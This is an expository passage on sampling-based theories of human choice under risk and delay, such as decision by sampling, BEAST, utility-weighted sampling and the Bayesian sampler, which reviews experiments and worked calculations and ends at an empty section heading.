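Economists and psychologists usually describe choices with curves. In expected utility theory, the utility curve for money is typically concave, so each extra pound adds less utility than the one before. In prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky introduced in 1979, losses also weigh more than equal gains, and people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. These curves summarize what people choose, and Stewart and colleagues try to explain them by assuming that memory reflects the amounts people come across in daily life.

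"Decision by Sampling" estimated the distribution of remembered gains from a year of payments into current accounts at a leading UK bank. Small payments were common and large ones rare, with frequency falling roughly as a power of the amount. An increase from £100 to £200 therefore passes many more remembered gains than an increase from £900 to £1,000, which makes the value curve concave. The prices of 9,756 supermarket products followed the same pattern.

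How well the curve matches people's choices depends on the range of amounts used to fit it. If the frequency of a gain g is proportional to g^γ, its rank is proportional to g^(γ+1). The best-fitting γ for the bank credits was −0.93, which gives a power of 0.07 and makes £1,000 worth only 5% more than £500. Stewart later fitted the curve only to amounts up to about £1,500 and got a power of 0.47, which makes £1,000 worth 39% more. That is close to the powers of 0.43 to 0.54 from earlier studies, some of which asked people how much money would make them twice as happy. Over the full range of payments, his estimate fell to 0.11. He thinks this is because people don't sample at random. On his account, someone considering a salary or a house price recalls other large sums, not the price of a cup of coffee. This is plausible, but it means the theory needs a rule for which memories come to mind,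 and the good match at small amounts depends partly on his choice of cutoff.

Payments out of the accounts followed a similar pattern, with a power of −0.96. Small debits were relatively more common than small credits, because people receive a salary in one sum and spend it in many smaller ones. A £50 loss therefore outranks a larger share of remembered losses than a £50 gain does of remembered gains, so losses weigh more than equal gains. This is the weakest of the derivations, because the two powers differ by only 0.03 and most debits pay for something, so people may not remember a grocery bill as a loss.

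Shorter delays are better, so the value of a delay is the share of remembered delays that are longer. The researchers counted search-engine hits for phrases such as "a day" and "24 hours", for periods of up to a year, and found that frequency was roughly proportional to the delay raised to the power −1.5. Counts from newspapers gave powers between −1.4 and −1.7. With a power of −1.5 and remembered delays starting at one day, the share longer than t days is 1/√t, so half are longer than 4 days and a quarter are longer than 16.

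Multiplying each amount by 1/√t, where t is the delay in days, reproduces a well-known reversal. Many people prefer 110 in 11 days to 100 in 10 days, but 100 in 1 day to 110 in 2 days. The later payment is worth 33.2 against 31.6 for the sooner one in the first choice, and 78 against 100 in the second. A person who discounted by a constant percentage per day would choose the later payment both times or the sooner one both times. The theory also fits a finding that people discount delayed rewards more when they have to keep something else in memory. They can then hold fewer long delays in mind for comparison, so any wait looks bad compared with no wait. The theory cannot explain why people discount large sums less than small ones, unless large sums also bring long delays to mind.

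For probabilities, the researchers took 71 everyday phrases and asked 40 people how many red balls out of 100 each one implied. They then counted the phrases in a collection of about 100 million words of British English, adjusting for uses that had nothing to do with chance. "Never" came up about 38,600 times, "possible" 6,300 times and "fifty-fifty chance" nine times. Because the extremes are so common, rank rises steeply near 0 and near 1 and slowly in between. They summarized the result with a standard one-parameter weighting curve:

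w(p) = p^β / (p^β + (1 − p)^β)^(1/β)

The best fit was β = 0.59. Studies of choices between gambles had found 0.56, 0.61 and 0.71. At 0.59, a 10% chance counts as 19% and an 80% chance as 59%. This weighting favours the rare-win gamble (a 10% chance of 32 points) over the frequent-win gamble, and the Haifa students also tended to choose the rare-win gamble when they read the odds.

Much of this depends on the word "never", which makes up about 61% of the uses of all the phrases that people placed below even odds. A sentence like "he never calls" probably doesn't leave a probability in anyone's memory. Stewart and colleagues also have an argument that doesn't depend on language. If a few events are common and most are rare, one of any two events will usually be much likelier than the other, so relative probabilities near 0 and 1 will be the most familiar.

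A study by Windschitl and Wells, which Stewart describes, gives better evidence that people judge chances by comparison. People who held 21 lottery tickets thought their chances were better when the other players held 15, 14, 13, 13 and 12 than when the others held 52, 6, 2, 2 and 5. The chance of winning was 24% in both cases because the others held 67 tickets in total, but 21 is larger than all five numbers in the first case and only four in the second.

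### From values to choices

A gamble has both a prize and a probability, so the theory needs a way to combine them. In the version that Stewart developed with Simpson, a person picks a prize or a probability at random from one of the options and compares it with another number from the options or from memory. If the first number is better, its option gets a point, and the person chooses an option once it leads by T points. The driver who waits for one route to lead by T samples follows the same stopping rule. With T = 3 and a 55% chance that each point goes to option A, the person chooses A 65% of the time.

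With no parameters fitted to the data, this version predicted the majority's choice in all 16 problems that Stewart and Simpson took from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper. Expected utility theory multiplies the utility of a prize by its probability, but in this version the prize and the probability add wins separately. A large prize therefore brings its option the same number of wins whether the chance of getting it is one in two or one in a thousand. Stewart thinks the evidence doesn't favour multiplying, a view he calls controversial, and he knew of no study that had compared adding with multiplying on people's choices between gambles.

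*Multialternative Decision by Sampling* (Noguchi and Stewart, 2018) extends the theory to choices among three or more options, using evidence from eye movements. People tend to look back and forth between two options on one feature at a time, and they do so more when the options are similar. The model therefore makes the probability of evaluating a value proportional to its total similarity to the other values. Each other value adds exp(−3D) to this total, where D is the gap between the two as a fraction of that other value, so a price 10% away adds 0.74 and one 50% away adds 0.22. A 10% advantage wins a comparison half the time, and a 20% advantage wins more than 99% of the time. The model reaches a decision after about 2.5 comparisons on average.

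This is enough to produce three effects that softmax choice with fixed values can't explain. Suppose Car A uses less fuel and Car B is cheaper. If a dealer adds a car slightly worse than A on both fuel use and price, people become more likely to choose A. Under softmax, a new option can only take customers from the existing ones, but in this model A gains because it beats the new car on both features, while B beats it only on price. If the new car instead uses even less fuel than A and costs much more, A becomes the middle option and gains again, because it resembles both neighbours and so gets the most evaluations. A near-copy of B takes more customers from B than from A, because the differences between B and its copy are too small to win comparisons.

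Noguchi and Stewart tested these effects online with 503 people, who chose between products such as mouthwash and chocolates. After excluding 150 people who had picked a plainly inferior product in a control question, they found all three effects in the remaining 353, but two rival models predicted the choices about equally well. Neither rival reduces each comparison to a win or a loss, so the experiment is better evidence for comparison between options in general than for rank in particular.

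### Does only rank matter?

People seem to judge an amount by its position within the range as well as by its rank. Brown and colleagues surveyed employees at many UK companies and found that satisfaction with pay depended on where a salary ranked within the company, even after allowing for its size, and on where it fell between the lowest and highest salaries. Parducci's range-frequency theory, which dates from the 1960s, treats the value of something as a weighted average of its rank and its position within the range.

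Stewart and colleagues reply that memory can supply the second component. Suppose a share w of the comparison amounts comes from the company and the rest from elsewhere, spread evenly between the company's lowest and highest salaries. The chance that a salary x wins a comparison is then

w × rank + (1 − w) × (x − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

which is Parducci's formula. The difficulty is that the outside amounts have to spread out or bunch up to match each new set. If a new director joins on an enormous salary, the salaries that a clerk remembers from elsewhere stay the same, so the clerk's pay should lose no value in those comparisons.

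A more promising reply is that some amounts are easier to remember than others. Noguchi and Stewart mention earlier work that joined decision by sampling to a computational model of memory, though they don't need it for their own results. In many models of memory, an item that stands apart from the rest is easier to recall. Suppose the amounts are £10, £11, £12 and £50. With equal recall, £12 is larger than two of the other three and has a value of 0.67. If £50 is twice as likely to come to mind because it stands out, the value of £12 falls to 0.5. If the top amount were £13 instead, it would no longer stand out and the value of £12 would return to about 0.67, although its rank is the same in both sets. Stretching the range can therefore change values even though people only count favourable comparisons. This explanation needs an extra assumption about recall, which researchers would have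 to test separately.

### Changing the amounts people have seen

Decision by sampling was built to explain curves that psychologists already knew, so a better test is to change the amounts people have seen and check whether their choices change too. In an experiment by Ungemach and colleagues, which Noguchi and Stewart summarize, shoppers leaving a supermarket chose between a 55% chance of £0.50 and a 15% chance of £1.50. The more prices on their receipts fell between £0.50 and £1.50, the more often they chose the £1.50 gamble. The theory predicts this because each price in between widens the gap in rank between the two prizes. In a companion experiment, people planned for their birthdays before choosing between sooner and later payments. One attempt to replicate it failed, but another study using birthdays succeeded.

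Stewart reports a similar result for a choice between a 30% chance of 100 points and a 40% chance of 75. People first made eight other choices. When those choices had amounts between 75 and 100 points and probabilities from 10% to 60%, most people took the larger prize. When they had amounts from 25 to 150 points and probabilities between 30% and 40%, most took the better odds. A difference seemed larger when more of the recent numbers fell within it.

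Stewart, Reimers and Harris (2015), in *On the Origin of Utility, Weighting, and Discounting Functions*, tried to reshape the whole utility curve by changing the prizes people saw. They had 41 Warwick students make 150 choices between gambles such as a 60% chance of £200 and a sure £10, and paid them a small fraction of their winnings from two of the choices. One group saw prizes of £10, £20, £50, £100, £200 and £500, and the other saw £10, £310, £410, £460, £490 and £500. If value is rank within the set, £200 has a value of 0.8 in the first group and £310 has a value of 0.2 in the second.

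The best-fitting utility curve was concave in the first group and convex in the second. The researchers set the utility of £500 at 1 in both groups, and on that scale £200 had a higher utility in the first group than £310 had in the second.

Stewart and colleagues repeated the experiment with 56 other students, using one set of mostly small prizes and one of evenly spaced prizes. The £100 and £200 prizes appeared in both sets and were valued more highly in the first, where they outranked more of the other prizes. An online version with hypothetical prizes gave the same result for these two amounts, though the difference in the overall curvature of the value curves fell just short of statistical significance. Changing the mix of probabilities or delays also changed the corresponding curves. The researchers report that these effects were about as large as the differences between individuals.

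The results depend on the model used to fit the utility curves, which assumes that people multiply probability by utility and choose each option with a probability proportional to a power of the product. If people don't do this, the error will distort the fitted curve, and may distort it differently for different sets of gambles. Two groups with identical preferences could then appear to have different utility curves. Stewart's own version of decision by sampling adds where the fitted model multiplies, so if his theory is right, the fitted model is wrong. A more direct test would compare how the two groups chose between the same gambles, without fitting a curve. The supermarket and 30%-or-40% experiments made that kind of comparison, so they are better evidence that context affects choice, although they provide less information about the shape of any curve.

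### The dispute over loss aversion

The same question about fitted models led to an open dispute over loss aversion. Researchers often measure loss aversion by asking people to accept or reject gambles with a 50% chance of winning one amount and a 50% chance of losing another. In prospect theory, λ is how many times as much a loss weighs as an equal gain. At λ = 2, a person needs a chance of winning £20 to make up for an equal chance of losing £10.

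Walasek and Stewart (2014), in *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse*, varied the ranges of gains and losses. Suppose gains run up to £40 and losses up to £20. A £10 gain is then larger than a quarter of the gains a person has seen, while a £10 loss is larger than half the losses, so the loss should seem larger. If the ranges are swapped, the gain should seem larger. In four experiments, they found loss aversion, no loss aversion or its reverse, depending on the ranges.

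In *No Evidence for Loss Aversion Disappearance and Reversal*, André and de Langhe (2021) object that Walasek and Stewart estimated λ from different gambles in different conditions, so the estimate can change even if people's preferences don't. For example, a person who accepts any gamble whose gain exceeds its loss by more than £5 needs a gain of more than £15 against a £10 loss, which looks like λ = 1.5, but more than £45 against a £40 loss, which looks like λ = 1.13. When André and de Langhe estimated λ only from the gambles that all conditions shared, they found no difference between conditions.

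Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2021) concede the point about λ in their reply, *Acceptance of Mixed Gambles Is Sensitive to the Range of Gains*. But they note that people accepted the shared gambles at very different rates in different conditions, in the direction that decision by sampling predicts. They also argue that λ is too unreliable for the lack of a difference to mean much. They split a large set of earlier choices into random halves and estimated each person's λ from each half. Someone in the middle of the ranking on one half could be among the most or the least loss-averse on the other. They attribute this to bias from fitting an imperfect model, which changes with the set of gambles. By the same reasoning, the fitted utility curves from 2015 are less secure than they first seemed.

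As the reply acknowledges, acceptance rates don't show whether a person rejects a gamble because the loss weighs heavily or because they dislike gambling in general. André and de Langhe had suggested separating the two by measuring how fast rejections increase with the stakes, and they found no difference between conditions on that measure. They responded in *How (Not) To Test Theory with Data* that a theory should be tested on data only it predicts, that researchers shouldn't ignore contrary data, and that they should fix a flawed experiment.

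The difference in acceptance rates is still hard to dismiss, because a person with fixed preferences who judged each gamble separately would accept a shared gamble equally often whatever the other gambles were. But decision by sampling isn't the only explanation. Someone who aims to accept the better half of the gambles would also accept a gamble to win or lose £10 when most others had large losses, and reject it when most had large gains. That person would be ranking whole gambles, rather than comparing gains with gains and losses with losses as decision by sampling assumes.

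Keeping the range constant and changing only how the amounts are distributed within it isolates rank better. Walasek and Stewart (2018) did this in *Context-Dependent Sensitivity to Losses* and found a small but reliable change in acceptance rates. The effect was about as large as that of changing the range, which was itself smaller than in earlier work. *Losing my loss aversion* also reproduces the effect of range. When losses covered the wider range, most participants gave gains more weight than losses, but this reversal was less common than ordinary loss aversion was in the opposite condition. Decision by sampling can explain the asymmetry if people also remember amounts from outside the laboratory, where small losses are more common than small gains. But this assumption makes the theory harder to refute, because nobody measures those memories and a weak or lopsided effect can always be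 attributed to them.

### What "true utility" could mean

Stewart and colleagues leave open whether people have a true utility curve. People may have none, and their preferences may seem stable only because the amounts they encounter stay much the same. Or they may have a stable curve that recent experience distorts. The results show that any such curve must be easy to distort, but they can't rule out that one exists.

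If the theory is right, an amount has no value without other amounts to compare it with, because N is then 1 and the relative-rank formula gives 0/0. The nearest thing to a true value is the amount's relative rank among all the amounts in a person's memory, which is also the average of the values they would assign on different occasions if they sampled at random. This rank would change if they moved to a more expensive city or took a better-paid job, and it would be higher for someone who had mostly handled small sums. A utility curve inferred from a person's choices would therefore reflect partly that history and partly the questions they were asked.

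A larger gain ranks above every remembered amount that a smaller one ranks above, so people would still prefer £200 to £100 in any context. But how much better £200 seems would depend on the context, and that determines whether they would risk the £100 to get it.

A gain's rank among remembered amounts can mean more if those amounts are sums the person might need, such as the rent or a repair bill. In an argument that Stewart and colleagues compare with their own, Bordley and LiCalzi define the value of a gain as the probability that it meets a target the person is unsure of. The calculation is the same, since it gives the share of reference amounts that the gain reaches. If the reference amounts are possible needs, a value of 0.8 for £200 means that £200 would be enough in four cases out of five, which a person would have good reason to care about. The value would have no such meaning if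 the person recalled the prices of the last few groceries, even though they would choose in the same way.

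## Samples that are biased or depend on one another

The simplest sampling models assume that each sample is drawn independently from the correct probabilities. Someone who decides from two or three such samples is often wrong, but their estimates are right on average. If the samples instead come from a short run of personal experience, a memory that favours dramatic events, or a train of thought in which each idea follows from the last, the estimates are biased as well as noisy.

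### Learning the odds by trying the options

Most people choose a restaurant or a route home based on what happened the last few times, without reading any odds. Psychologists call these choices decisions from experience. To study them, they show people two buttons on a screen, each linked to a hidden gamble. Each press shows one outcome of that button's gamble. People press as often as they like without winning or losing anything, then choose one button to play for money.

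Hertwig and Pleskac (2010), in *Decisions from experience*, gave 265 students in Michigan twelve such choices, including the frequent-win gamble (an 80% chance of 4 points) and the rare-win gamble (a 10% chance of 32 points), each against a sure 3 points. One group read the true odds and a second pressed the buttons. Each member of a third group read a description based on the frequencies a partner in the second group had seen.

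| Share who took the gamble | Read the true odds | Pressed the buttons | Read a partner's frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent-win gamble | 26% | 60% | 50% |
| Rare-win gamble | 44% | 18% | 33% |

People who learn by trying behave as if rare events, such as the loss in the frequent-win gamble, matter less than their probability warrants, partly because they may never see them. The chance of missing an event with probability p in k draws is (1 − p)^k. The students typically pressed each button six times, so a student had a 53% chance of never seeing the 32 points. Even with ten draws the chance is 35%. The observed frequency is still correct on average, because the few people who see the event twice or more greatly overestimate it. But in ten draws, 35% of people see too few wins and only 26% see too many. Because more people underestimate the frequency than overestimate it, counts of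 choices show a bias even though the average observed frequency is correct.

This doesn't explain the whole pattern. If each student had taken the button with the higher average after six draws, 66% would have chosen the frequent-win gamble over the sure 3, close to the 60% who did. By the same rule, 47% would have seen at least one win from the rare-win gamble and chosen it, and the share would be at least 30% for any number of draws from four upwards. Only 18% took it. Students who read their partner's frequencies had the same information, and 33% of them took it. So something between seeing the rare win and choosing also reduces its effect on the choice.

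Hotaling, Donkin and colleagues (2022) suggest in *MEM-EX* that people sample a second time, from memory. In their model, a person stores every outcome seen for each option, then recalls between one and eight of them at random and compares the averages. Someone who has seen ten outcomes of the rare-win gamble, one of them a win, and recalls six (possibly the same one twice) has a 53% chance of not recalling the win. Other parts of the model can give the win more weight. People may misremember an outcome, and because most outcomes are zeros, most mistakes turn a zero into a win. If they misremember one outcome in ten, a win that came up 10% of the time makes up 18% of the outcomes in memory. Striking outcomes may also come to mind more easily. Hotaling and colleagues showed everyone outcomes in exactly the true proportions, so unlucky draws could not explain any effects. They report that their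 model predicted choices in five experiments better than its rivals.

### Why people stop after a few draws

Pressing a button takes almost no effort, yet in five other studies that Hertwig and Pleskac review, people typically stopped after 9 to 19 presses in total. The exception was a study with payoffs about ten times higher, where they made 33. This fits the idea that people weigh the value of more samples against the time they take. Limited memory may also play a part, since people with a larger working memory drew more samples.

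Another reason, according to Hertwig and Pleskac, is that small samples make choices look easier than they are. They call this the amplification effect. Someone who draws seven zeros from the rare-win gamble sees a difference of 3 points between the options, when the true difference is 0.2. In a simulation of 1,000 random pairs of gambles, the true difference averaged 15.2 points, but the expected apparent difference was 23.1 after two draws from each option and 17.2 after ten. The apparent difference often favors the worse gamble, but choosing by it still identified the better one about 60% of the time after one draw from each option, 78% after five and 81% after seven. Increasing the draws from ten to twenty added only two percentage points.

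The students rated how hard each choice was, from 1 to 6. The median was 3 for those who read the true odds and 2 for those who pressed the buttons. Those who pressed 12 times or fewer found choosing easier than those who pressed more, but they may have stopped early because they found the choice easy. The third group is better evidence, because its members did no searching and still found the choices easier when their partner had drawn few outcomes. This shows that small samples make choices feel easier, but not that people stop sampling for that reason. Amplification is greatest after one or two draws, and people usually keep drawing well past that.

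### BEAST and the prediction contests

Best Estimate And Sampling Tools, or BEAST, is a model of choice that combines a few mental samples with the correct expected value. Erev, Ert and colleagues (2017), in *From Anomalies to Forecasts*, designed it to reproduce 14 known patterns in how people choose between gambles, with a single set of parameters. The chooser takes option A over option B if

[EV(A) − EV(B)] + [S(A) − S(B)] + e > 0

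Here EV is the expected value and S is the average of one, two or three imagined outcomes, depending on the person. The error e follows a normal distribution, with a standard deviation from 0 to 7 points that also depends on the person. Erev and colleagues included samples as well as error because people's choices vary more when the payoffs vary more. People choose 3 over 2 97% of the time, but they choose a sure 18 over an even chance of 64 or −33 only 68% of the time, although the gap in expected value is larger in the second choice.

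Each imagined outcome comes from one of four "tools". In the frequent-win gamble, the unbiased tool draws a 4 with 80% probability. The uniform tool ignores the odds and draws 4 or 0 with equal probability. The pessimistic tool goes straight to the worst case, which is 0. The sign tool only registers whether a payoff is positive, so a win looks exactly as good as the sure 3 and a zero looks much worse. The three biased tools all make the gamble look worse than it is, and a chooser starts out using them for most samples. The share of biased samples is

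b / (b + 1 + t^c)

where t is the number of results the person has seen, and b and c vary from person to person. With b = 3 and c = 0.5, the share falls from 75% at the start to 37.5% after 16 results. An unbiased sample is now a memory of one earlier round. Since the gamble beat the sure 3 in most rounds, the model comes to favour it.

People did the same. In repeated choices by 125 students, the share choosing a gamble that usually won rose from 42% before any feedback to 60% with it. When the gamble usually lost, its share fell. Before feedback, 39% took a 5% chance of 20 over a sure 1, and 33% did so once they saw results. These students had the true odds on the screen throughout and saw what both options paid in every round. People can therefore underweight rare events even when they know the odds, which is good evidence that they rely on a few remembered cases despite having better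 information.

Erev and colleagues then invited other researchers to predict choices in 60 new problems. Of the 25 models submitted, variants of BEAST took the top 12 places. They measured a model's accuracy as the number of people whose choices one would have to average to predict the next person's choices as well as the model does. BEAST scored 12.1, and the winning variant, which adds a dislike of complicated gambles with widely spread payoffs, scored 13.5. A standard machine-learning method predicted very poorly from the payoffs and probabilities alone, but matched BEAST when it was also given features based on BEAST's assumptions.

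In a second contest in 2018, a machine-learning system that used BEAST's predictions as an input won with a score of 23.7, and a purely psychological model based on BEAST came second with 22.7 (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019, *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*). *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) credits BEAST with winning both contests, but a variant of BEAST won the first and the machine-learning system won the second. Plonsky and colleagues also compared the older theories on 48 problems with stated odds and no feedback. BEAST scored 15.2, a version of prospect theory with noise 7.2, and decision by sampling 3.2. The low score for decision by sampling counts against the idea that people only rank amounts, although BEAST had the advantage of parameters fitted to more data.

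Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning*, report that the hybrid also beat neural networks and dozens of psychological models on two large datasets. They argue that building on BEAST helps even where BEAST alone predicts poorly. Hotaling and colleagues found that their memory model outperformed BEAST on decisions from experience, though they compared the models on their own experiments and didn't adapt BEAST to them.

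These contests don't show that sampling accounts for most of the variation in choice. BEAST gives everyone the exact expected value, which nobody could get from three samples, and it adds an error that has nothing to do with samples. In the 2017 analysis, removing either sensitivity to expected value or the preference for whichever option usually pays more made predictions much worse, while removing any one of the other tendencies made little difference. BEAST also redraws its samples for every choice, so it predicted that students would repeat their previous choice less than 65% of the time. They repeated it 87% of the time before feedback and 83% with it. Erev and colleagues suggest that a chooser might keep the same samples for several rounds.

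### Bringing extreme outcomes to mind more often

BEAST's biased tools summarize what people do, whereas Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu, in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, ask which bias would be useful to someone with time for only a few samples. In Russian roulette, a person who imagines outcomes in proportion to their probability needs 51 samples to be 99.99% sure of imagining the bullet. To have even a 50% chance of imagining a one-in-a-million disaster, they would need almost 700,000 samples.

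Statisticians handle such cases with importance sampling. They deliberately draw the important cases too often, then give each one less weight to compensate. With this method, the error of an estimate is smallest if the chance of drawing an outcome is proportional to

probability × |utility − expected utility|

A chooser can't use this rule directly because it requires the expected utility, which they are trying to find. Lieder and colleagues replace it with the average utility of similar past decisions, or with zero if the chooser has none to draw on. They call the result utility-weighted sampling. For a choice between two options, the relevant utility is the difference between their payoffs, so a chooser never samples an event in which both pay the same.

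If utility equals points, winning the rare-win gamble is 29 points better than taking the sure 3 and has a probability of 0.1, so its weight is 29 × 0.1 = 2.9. Losing is 3 points worse and has a probability of 0.9, so its weight is 2.7. The chooser therefore imagines winning 2.9/5.6 = 52% of the time, although it happens 10% of the time. The correction step divides each sample's influence by the size of its difference. In 56 typical samples, the 29 wins count 1/29 each and the 27 losses count 1/3 each, for total weights of 1 and 9. These match the true odds, so the weighted average is (29 − 27)/10 = 0.2, the gamble's correct advantage.

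With few samples, the correction can't remove the bias. If the only sample is a win, it gets all the weight whatever its size, and the gamble seems 29 points better than the sure thing. Averaged over many single samples, the estimated advantage is 13.6 points instead of 0.2. The bias inflates what people would pay for a long shot and how often they think it wins, but it distorts choices less. A chooser who picks whichever option did better in the imagined case takes the rare-win gamble 52% of the time and the frequent-win gamble 57% of the time, compared with 10% and 80% for unweighted single samples. With exact utilities, the better option is always chosen more than half the time. Lieder and colleagues reproduce the familiar distortions, such as liking both lottery tickets and insurance, by adding noise to the utilities, which can flip the sign of a small difference but rarely that of a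 large one.

To test the idea, they asked 100 people online to estimate how many American adults had experienced each of a list of events in 2015 and to rate how extreme each event was. After excluding 22 people who failed attention checks, they found that people tended to overestimate more extreme events more (a rank correlation of 0.46 across 37 events). People overestimated murder by a factor of 159 and underestimated the number who had moved home by half. But more extreme events were also generally rarer (a correlation of −0.67), and people tend to overestimate anything rare.

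An experiment by Madan and colleagues, which Lieder and colleagues reanalyse, separates the two. People chose between doors, some of which gave a sure 20 points and some an even chance of 40 or 0. Other doors took away the same amounts. Both outcomes of each risky door were equally frequent, but the extreme one came to mind first more often and people thought it more common. Utility-weighted sampling with four samples reproduces this, but exaggerates how common people think the extremes are. It also correctly predicts more gambling over gains than over losses. When the experimenters added 40 points to every outcome, so that nobody could lose points, people still avoided the risky door that could give the least, choosing it 14% of the time, while the model predicted 31%.

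Lieder and colleagues also predicted choices between gambles with stated odds, using data from an earlier contest. Their model had a mean squared error of 0.027, against 0.084 for prospect theory without noise. Prospect theory with noise did better than both, at 0.012. Their model fitted best with ten samples and a 7% chance of choosing at random, compared with four samples for the door task. The evidence that extreme events come to mind too easily is therefore stronger than the evidence that people weight them by this particular formula. The rare win of 32 points is also extreme for its gamble, but only 18% of the students who pressed buttons chose that gamble. Any tendency to remember extremes could not have influenced students who never saw the win.

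### Samples that start from the last one

So far each sample, biased or not, has been independent of the one before. In Markov chain Monte Carlo, an algorithm that moves step by step between neighbouring possibilities, each sample starts from the last. Suppose someone estimating a cake's total baking time has 45 minutes in mind. They consider 50, and move there if it is more probable. If it is only half as probable, they move half the time and otherwise stay at 45. Their position depends on where they started until they have taken many steps.

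Lieder, Griffiths, Huys and Goodman (2018), in *The Anchoring Bias Reflects Rational Use of Cognitive Resources*, use this to explain anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to stay near a number the person has just considered. In the classic demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel that stopped at 10 or 65, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower, and then asked for an estimate. The median answers were 25 and 45. In a simple chain, the expected position after n steps is

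centre + ρ^n × (start − centre)

where the centre is the middle of the person's beliefs and ρ is the correlation between neighbouring samples. The two starting points were 55 apart and the answers 20 apart, so ρ^n is 0.36. That would take about ten steps at ρ = 0.9, from beliefs centred on 34%. Each step removes a tenth of the remaining gap and so achieves less than the step before, while taking the same time. Stopping early can therefore make sense even though it leaves a bias towards the starting point.

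Mussweiler and Strack proposed another explanation for anchoring, in which asking people whether the answer is 65 brings to mind facts that fit a high answer. The bias would then be in what people sample rather than in how far they move from the anchor. People's answers alone can't distinguish the two explanations, because both predict estimates that lean towards the anchor.

Linked samples also carry less information than independent ones. In a long chain, N samples with correlation ρ between successive samples are worth about N(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent ones, so at ρ = 0.8 a person needs 45 to do as well as with five. Linked samples should also make successive answers resemble each other. When people repeatedly estimate the same interval of time, their errors do drift slowly over long stretches. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2018), in *Mental Sampling in Multimodal Representations*, point out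 that the errors of a simple chain drift too smoothly to match this pattern. They propose that people run several chains at once, some of which explore more widely, and let them swap places. This also helps people avoid getting stuck on one kind of answer when another is just as plausible.

### The mean and the spread of probability judgments

In *The Bayesian Sampler* (2020), Zhu, Sanborn and Chater explain why people's probability judgments are both inconsistent and biased towards the middle. Someone who imagines ten cases and finds rain in none of them shouldn't conclude that rain is impossible, because ten cases are too few. On this account people allow for that. If S of N samples show the event, they answer

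(S + a) / (N + 2a)

where a is a constant that says how strongly they expect middling probabilities. With N = 10 and a = 1, the lowest possible answer is 1/12, and an event with a true probability of 10% gets an average answer of 17%. If all probabilities are equally likely beforehand, the adjustment cuts the average squared error by a sixth, so the bias is the price of greater accuracy. It can also make a combination seem likelier than one of its parts. If someone takes only three samples for "rain and wind", with a true probability of 8%, the average answer is 25%, which is higher than the 17% for rain alone.

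Costello and Watts had proposed a rival account in which people count remembered cases without any adjustment but misread each with probability d. The average answer is then

m = (1 − 2d) × p + d

for a true probability p. The adjusted answers have exactly the same average if d = a/(N + 2a), so averages can't separate the two theories, but the spread can. If people misread cases, the variance of their answers is m(1 − m)/N. If they adjust, it is

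[m(1 − m) − d(1 − d)] / N

Both formulas give an inverted U, with answers varying most near 50% and least near the ends. That shape alone is weak evidence, since answers have less room to vary near the ends of a bounded scale. The formulas also make a more telling prediction, that variance plotted against m(1 − m) forms a straight line with slope 1/N. The line passes through the origin if people misread cases and below it if they adjust. For an impossible event with N = 10 and d = 1/12, people who misread would give answers with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, and people who adjust would give 8% every time.

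Sundh, Zhu, Chater and Sanborn (2023) compared these lines in *A Unified Explanation of Variability and Bias in Human Probability Judgments*, using existing and new data. They concluded that people rely on a small number of samples and adjust for it. However, their estimate of that number assumes the samples are independent. If each sample resembles the last, the slope reflects the number of independent samples that would provide the same information, and a person could have drawn many more.

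### Sampling and evidence accumulation

A chooser who samples until one option leads by a set number looks much like the chooser in the drift-diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff introduced to psychology in 1978. In that model a running total starts at zero. At every moment it gains a little evidence, which has an average rate v and random noise of size s, and the chooser responds when the total reaches a for one option or −a for the other. The chance of taking the first option is

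1 / (1 + exp(−2av/s²))

and the average time to decide is (a/v) × tanh(av/s²). If v is proportional to the difference in value, the choice probabilities are exactly softmax, and the threshold a helps to set the inverse temperature. The model also predicts how long choices take, which can itself reveal something about preferences.

In both approaches, the chooser adds up increments until the total reaches a threshold, but the increments differ. In the usual drift-diffusion model, each increment is a noisy reading of how much better one option is, and the noise is equally large for all pairs of options. The frequent-win and rare-win gambles both beat the sure 3 by 0.2 on average, so with values in points the model predicts the same choices and decision times for both. In a sampling model, each increment is an imagined outcome or hypothesis, and the gamble's payoffs determine how much the increments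 vary. A researcher can remove this difference by letting v and s change from one gamble to the next, but then the drift-diffusion model no longer predicts how the payoffs affect the noise.

Some drift-diffusion models take their momentary evidence from memory, and Lieder and colleagues regard these as compatible with sampling. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sundh and colleagues, 2024) goes further, keeping the threshold but replacing noisy sensations with a chain of linked hypotheses to explain choices, response times and confidence together. It attributes most of the variation in people's answers to the mind's sampling rather than the senses, so people should still give different answers on different days even when they can study a perfectly clear picture for as long as they like.

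## How sampling noise differs from softmax noise in a single choice

Sampling noise and softmax noise are sometimes identical. The driver who imagines states of the traffic until one route leads by T takes the better route with probability p^T / (p^T + (1 − p)^T), where p is the posterior probability that this route is faster. Because p^T equals exp(T × ln p), this is the same as

q = exp(T ln p) / (exp(T ln p) + exp(T ln(1 − p)))

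This is exactly softmax choice, with the logarithm of each route's posterior probability as its value and T as the inverse temperature β. A driver who acts on the first sample has a β of 1, and one who waits for a lead of two has a β of 2. β is usually just fitted to the data, but here it measures how much the person thinks before acting.

An observer who records only the driver's choices can't tell the two rules apart. Decision times would help, because the softmax formula doesn't predict them, while a driver who waits for a lead of two needs four samples on average when p is 0.5 but only 2.2 when it is 0.95.

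The match depends on using log probabilities as the values. If the values are instead in dollars, with a dollar for the right route and nothing for the wrong one, the routes differ in expected value by 2p − 1. At p = 0.6, a driver who waits for a lead of two takes the better route 69% of the time, and softmax over dollars gives the same 69% if β is 4.05. At p = 0.99, that driver takes the worse route about once in 10,000 trips, while softmax with the same β does so once in 54.

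Each sample must also count as one vote, however much the better option wins by. In the rare-win gamble (a 10% chance of 32 points, against a sure 3), one imagined play in ten is a vote for gambling. A chooser who acts on the first vote gambles 10% of the time, and waiting for a lead of two votes lowers this to 1.2%. More sampling therefore leads the chooser to gamble less often, even though the gamble has the higher expected value (3.2 points). To find the option with the higher expected value, the chooser has to average the imagined payoffs instead of counting wins.

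### The same expected value, different choices

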